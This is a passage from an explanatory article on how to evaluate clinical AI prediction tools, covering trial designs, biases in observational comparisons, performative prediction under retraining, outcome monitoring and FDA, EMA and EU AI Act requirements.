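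*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from a different tool. On an 85-bed heart ward, the trial randomised 10,422 visits by cluster to beds with or without a display of the patient's changing risk. The score did identify sicker patients, since those with a large spike stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 for the others. But the display didn't reduce deaths, emergencies and other signs of deterioration. Neither trial required staff to respond in a particular way. The results may have differed because the first tool passed on nurses' worries that doctors might not have known about, while the second relied partly on heart and breathing monitors that the ward already had.

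The comparison in the second trial was also flawed, because staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, often sicker patients into them, and the analysis dropped patients once they moved. Suppose a tool with no effect is tested on two groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group will deteriorate. If staff move 30 of these 100 out of the comparison group and the analysis drops them, the comparison group's rate falls from 10% to 7.2%, and the tool looks harmful. Researchers can avoid this by counting every patient in the group they were first assigned to, although movement between groups then makes a real effect look smaller.

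Yin and colleagues combined randomised trials of predictive alerts outside intensive care and estimated an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with both a large benefit and serious harm. The estimate leaves out the CONCERN trial, which included intensive care units.

### When a hospital can't randomise everyone at once

Many hospitals want every ward to have a new tool eventually. A *stepped-wedge* trial randomizes the order in which wards get it. *Leveraging electronic medical records to evaluate a computerized decision support system* describes a trial that introduced a tool for a bloodstream infection to 134 wards in five German university hospitals, in nine steps. At each step, the wards still waiting show what happens without the tool. Analysts have to adjust for the date, because most of the data with the tool come from later months.

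*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a stepped-wedge trial of an alert for children at high risk of septic shock. The trial covered 200,354 visits to four emergency departments, of which 1,331 met the criteria for analysis. In this group, 39.0% of children with the alert and 38.9% of those without it received antibiotics and fluids within an hour. The odds ratio for shock was 1.12 (0.53 to 2.46), an interval wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction.

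Without randomisation, hospitals often compare outcomes before and after they introduce a tool. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) does this for 164,761 admissions to three Korean hospitals that started using an alert on different dates. Deaths were 15% lower afterwards (interval 10% to 21%). But the "before" period included South Korea's largest covid wave, in early 2022, so deaths might have fallen anyway, and the main analysis didn't adjust for the calendar year. In a second analysis, which compared matched patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still lower (risk ratio 0.71, interval 0.57 to 0.89). Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool. In October 2026, a team that includes company staff published a protocol for a randomised stepped-wedge trial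 of a cardiac-arrest prediction system (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*).

Wards that never got the tool can help separate its effect from other changes. Suppose deaths fall from 10% to 8% on wards with a new tool, and from 9% to 7.5% on similar wards without it. The tool's estimated effect is then a reduction of only half a percentage point, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Analysts call this method *difference-in-differences*. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes a study in which deaths seemed to fall after a tool arrived, but the estimate that used a control group was imprecise and consistent with no effect.

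Many tools raise an alert when a score passes a cut-off, so researchers can also compare patients just above it with patients just below it, as in the studies of credit limits. Near one such cut-off, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, estimated a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Fewer transfers are not always better, since the CONCERN tool seems to have prevented deaths partly by increasing transfers to intensive care.

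It is a mistake to compare patients whose alert led to a response with patients whose alert didn't. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 whom they did not, and found that the first group had about half the risk of cardiac arrest. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anybody came, would count as an arrest in the second, "usual care" group, which creates immortal time bias. Since the tool had flagged both groups, the study also couldn't show what would have happened without it.

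### Saying what "using the model" means

In *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for studies that use routine records. They argue that comparing "model-guided care" with "usual care" is too vague. They want researchers to specify whether doctors must follow the recommendation or may override it, and whether every prescribed treatment reaches the patient. These two choices give four ways of using a model, each to be compared with care without one. In the example of the 100 severe patients, the death rate would fall to 45% if doctors always followed the model and every treatment were delivered, and to 46.8% in the realistic version.

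Tracking how often doctors follow a model's advice overall isn't enough either. Yang and colleagues imagine a model that recommends treatment for everyone in two equally large groups. The treatment lowers one group's risk by 20 percentage points and does nothing for the other. If doctors follow the advice for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, the overall rate is 70%. Swapping the two rates leaves the overall rate at 70% but raises the average risk by four percentage points.

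What researchers can learn from records depends on whether the hospital had introduced the model and, if so, whether anyone recorded its use for each patient. If its use wasn't recorded, researchers can't infer it by recalculating the model's recommendations and counting how often treatment matched them. The invented doctors gave the drug to 80% of severe patients before the tool existed, so they would seem to have followed its advice 80% of the time. Even when a log shows that an alert appeared on a screen, the doctor may not have considered it. The framework helps researchers define a question, but it provides no method for estimating the answer, and the assumptions of earlier sections still apply.

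### Retraining on data the model has changed

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Developers usually notice only that the data have changed and retrain the model on newer records, but the new model's predictions then change the data again.

Suppose 60% of patients of a certain kind die without extra attention. Staff give patients more attention when their predicted risk is higher, and each point of predicted risk lowers the death rate by half a point:

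death rate = 60% − 0.5 × predicted risk

The first model learns from old records and predicts 60%. The hospital retrains it after each round.

| Round | Predicted risk | Deaths after staff respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 41.3% |
| After many rounds | 40% | 40% |

At 40%, the prediction matches the outcomes that follow from it, so retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*, and they prove when retraining will reach it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, gives the condition as

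ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The other two numbers depend on how the developers measure error: γ is how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from its best setting, and β is how much a change in the data can shift the direction in which training pushes the model. With squared error, γ / β is 1 here, and ε is 0.5, so retraining settles down.

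Predictions may never settle under repeated retraining if staff respond abruptly to them. Suppose staff give extra attention only to patients with a predicted risk above 45%, and that attention lowers the death rate from 60% to 30%. The first model predicts 60%, so staff give extra attention and 30% die. The retrained model predicts 30%, so staff stop giving extra attention and 60% die. The next model predicts 60% again, and the cycle repeats.

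A stable model can also lead to worse care. In the table, 40% of patients die once the model is stable, compared with 30% when staff used the first model. The first model looked badly calibrated because staff had responded to it, and correcting its calibration led to ten more deaths per hundred patients. Even a *performatively optimal* model, which has the smallest error on the data that it produces itself, is optimal only as a predictor. Here it would predict a death rate of 42.5%, and 38.75% of patients would die.

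The hospital could instead keep predicting the risk patients would face without the tool, which is 60% in the example. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, developers can re-estimate this risk from data collected after deployment, and retraining then leaves the model unchanged. Its predictions won't match observed deaths, so users have to know that 60% means the risk without the extra attention.

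Similar loops occur outside medicine. If police patrol where a model predicts crime, they may record more crime there, and the next model will learn from those records. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes how language models can degenerate when developers repeatedly train them on generated text, and cites research showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the process. Hospitals can get comparable data from patients whose clinicians decided on care without the tool.

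### What to monitor

A model can do harm while its accuracy stays stable or improves, so van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to focus instead on changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes. Changes in treatment show up first. At their radiotherapy centre, the share of patients with fast-growing tumours who got treatment would have dropped from 100% to zero as soon as the model came into use, while the extra deaths would have taken months to appear.

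To monitor treatment, a hospital needs a record of each step. Yang and colleagues recommend logging whether staff used the model, what they intended to do, what treatment the patient received and why anyone departed from the plan. If doctors received the model's alert but ignored it, a better alert or better training may help. If they prescribed a drug that the pharmacy had run out of, neither would help.

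The hospital should check outcomes separately for different groups of patients, because a tool can reduce deaths overall while increasing them among, say, older patients. It should choose a few groups in advance. If it checks 20 groups for a difference that would arise by chance one time in 20, it can expect about one false alarm even if the tool has no effect.

Comparisons over time have the same biases as any before-and-after study, so the best safeguard is to keep a small random group without the tool. Suppose a chain of hospitals treats 20,000 severe patients a year and withholds the tool from a random 5% of them. After one year, the difference in death rates between the two groups would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a very large harm but barely small enough to detect a three-point benefit. The chain should randomize wards or weeks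 instead of individual patients to limit spillover, although this makes the estimate less precise.

Keeping a comparison group can also harm patients. If the tool does lower deaths by three percentage points, leaving it out for 1,000 patients causes 30 deaths a year. Such a group is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the tool helps, and much harder after a convincing trial. A lender testing a new model can keep a comparison group more easily, because mistakes in lending usually cause financial losses rather than deaths.

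### What regulators ask for

Medical regulators mainly ask developers to show that their models predict well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined principles that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 2021 and 2023. Under these, developers can describe planned updates when first seeking approval, instead of applying again for each one, and should monitor the model in use. This monitoring seems to centre on predictive performance. A 2023 paper on AI by the European Medicines Agency, which regulates drugs, also recommends monitoring only predictive performance. A hospital could therefore follow this advice and miss a model that harms patients by making its own predictions come true. Makers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which doesn't usually require a trial of patients' outcomes.

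The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more kinds of decisions. Its high-risk category includes many medical devices, systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and some systems that help police or judges. Developers of these systems must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, allow for human oversight, and collect performance data after the system is on the market. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later inputs, the feedback problem described above. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, policing and justice, and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying both dates.

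The Act doesn't require a randomised trial or other direct evidence that people make better decisions with the system. EU medical device law does require makers to show a clinical benefit, but for software that benefit can be accurate information about the patient.

Requiring a full trial for every update would be impractical, since a trial can take years and developers may update a model several times a year. But regulators could ask for better evidence at little cost. Hospitals usually adopt a new tool at different times, so a developer could randomize which hospitals get it first and compare their patients' outcomes with those at hospitals still waiting for it.
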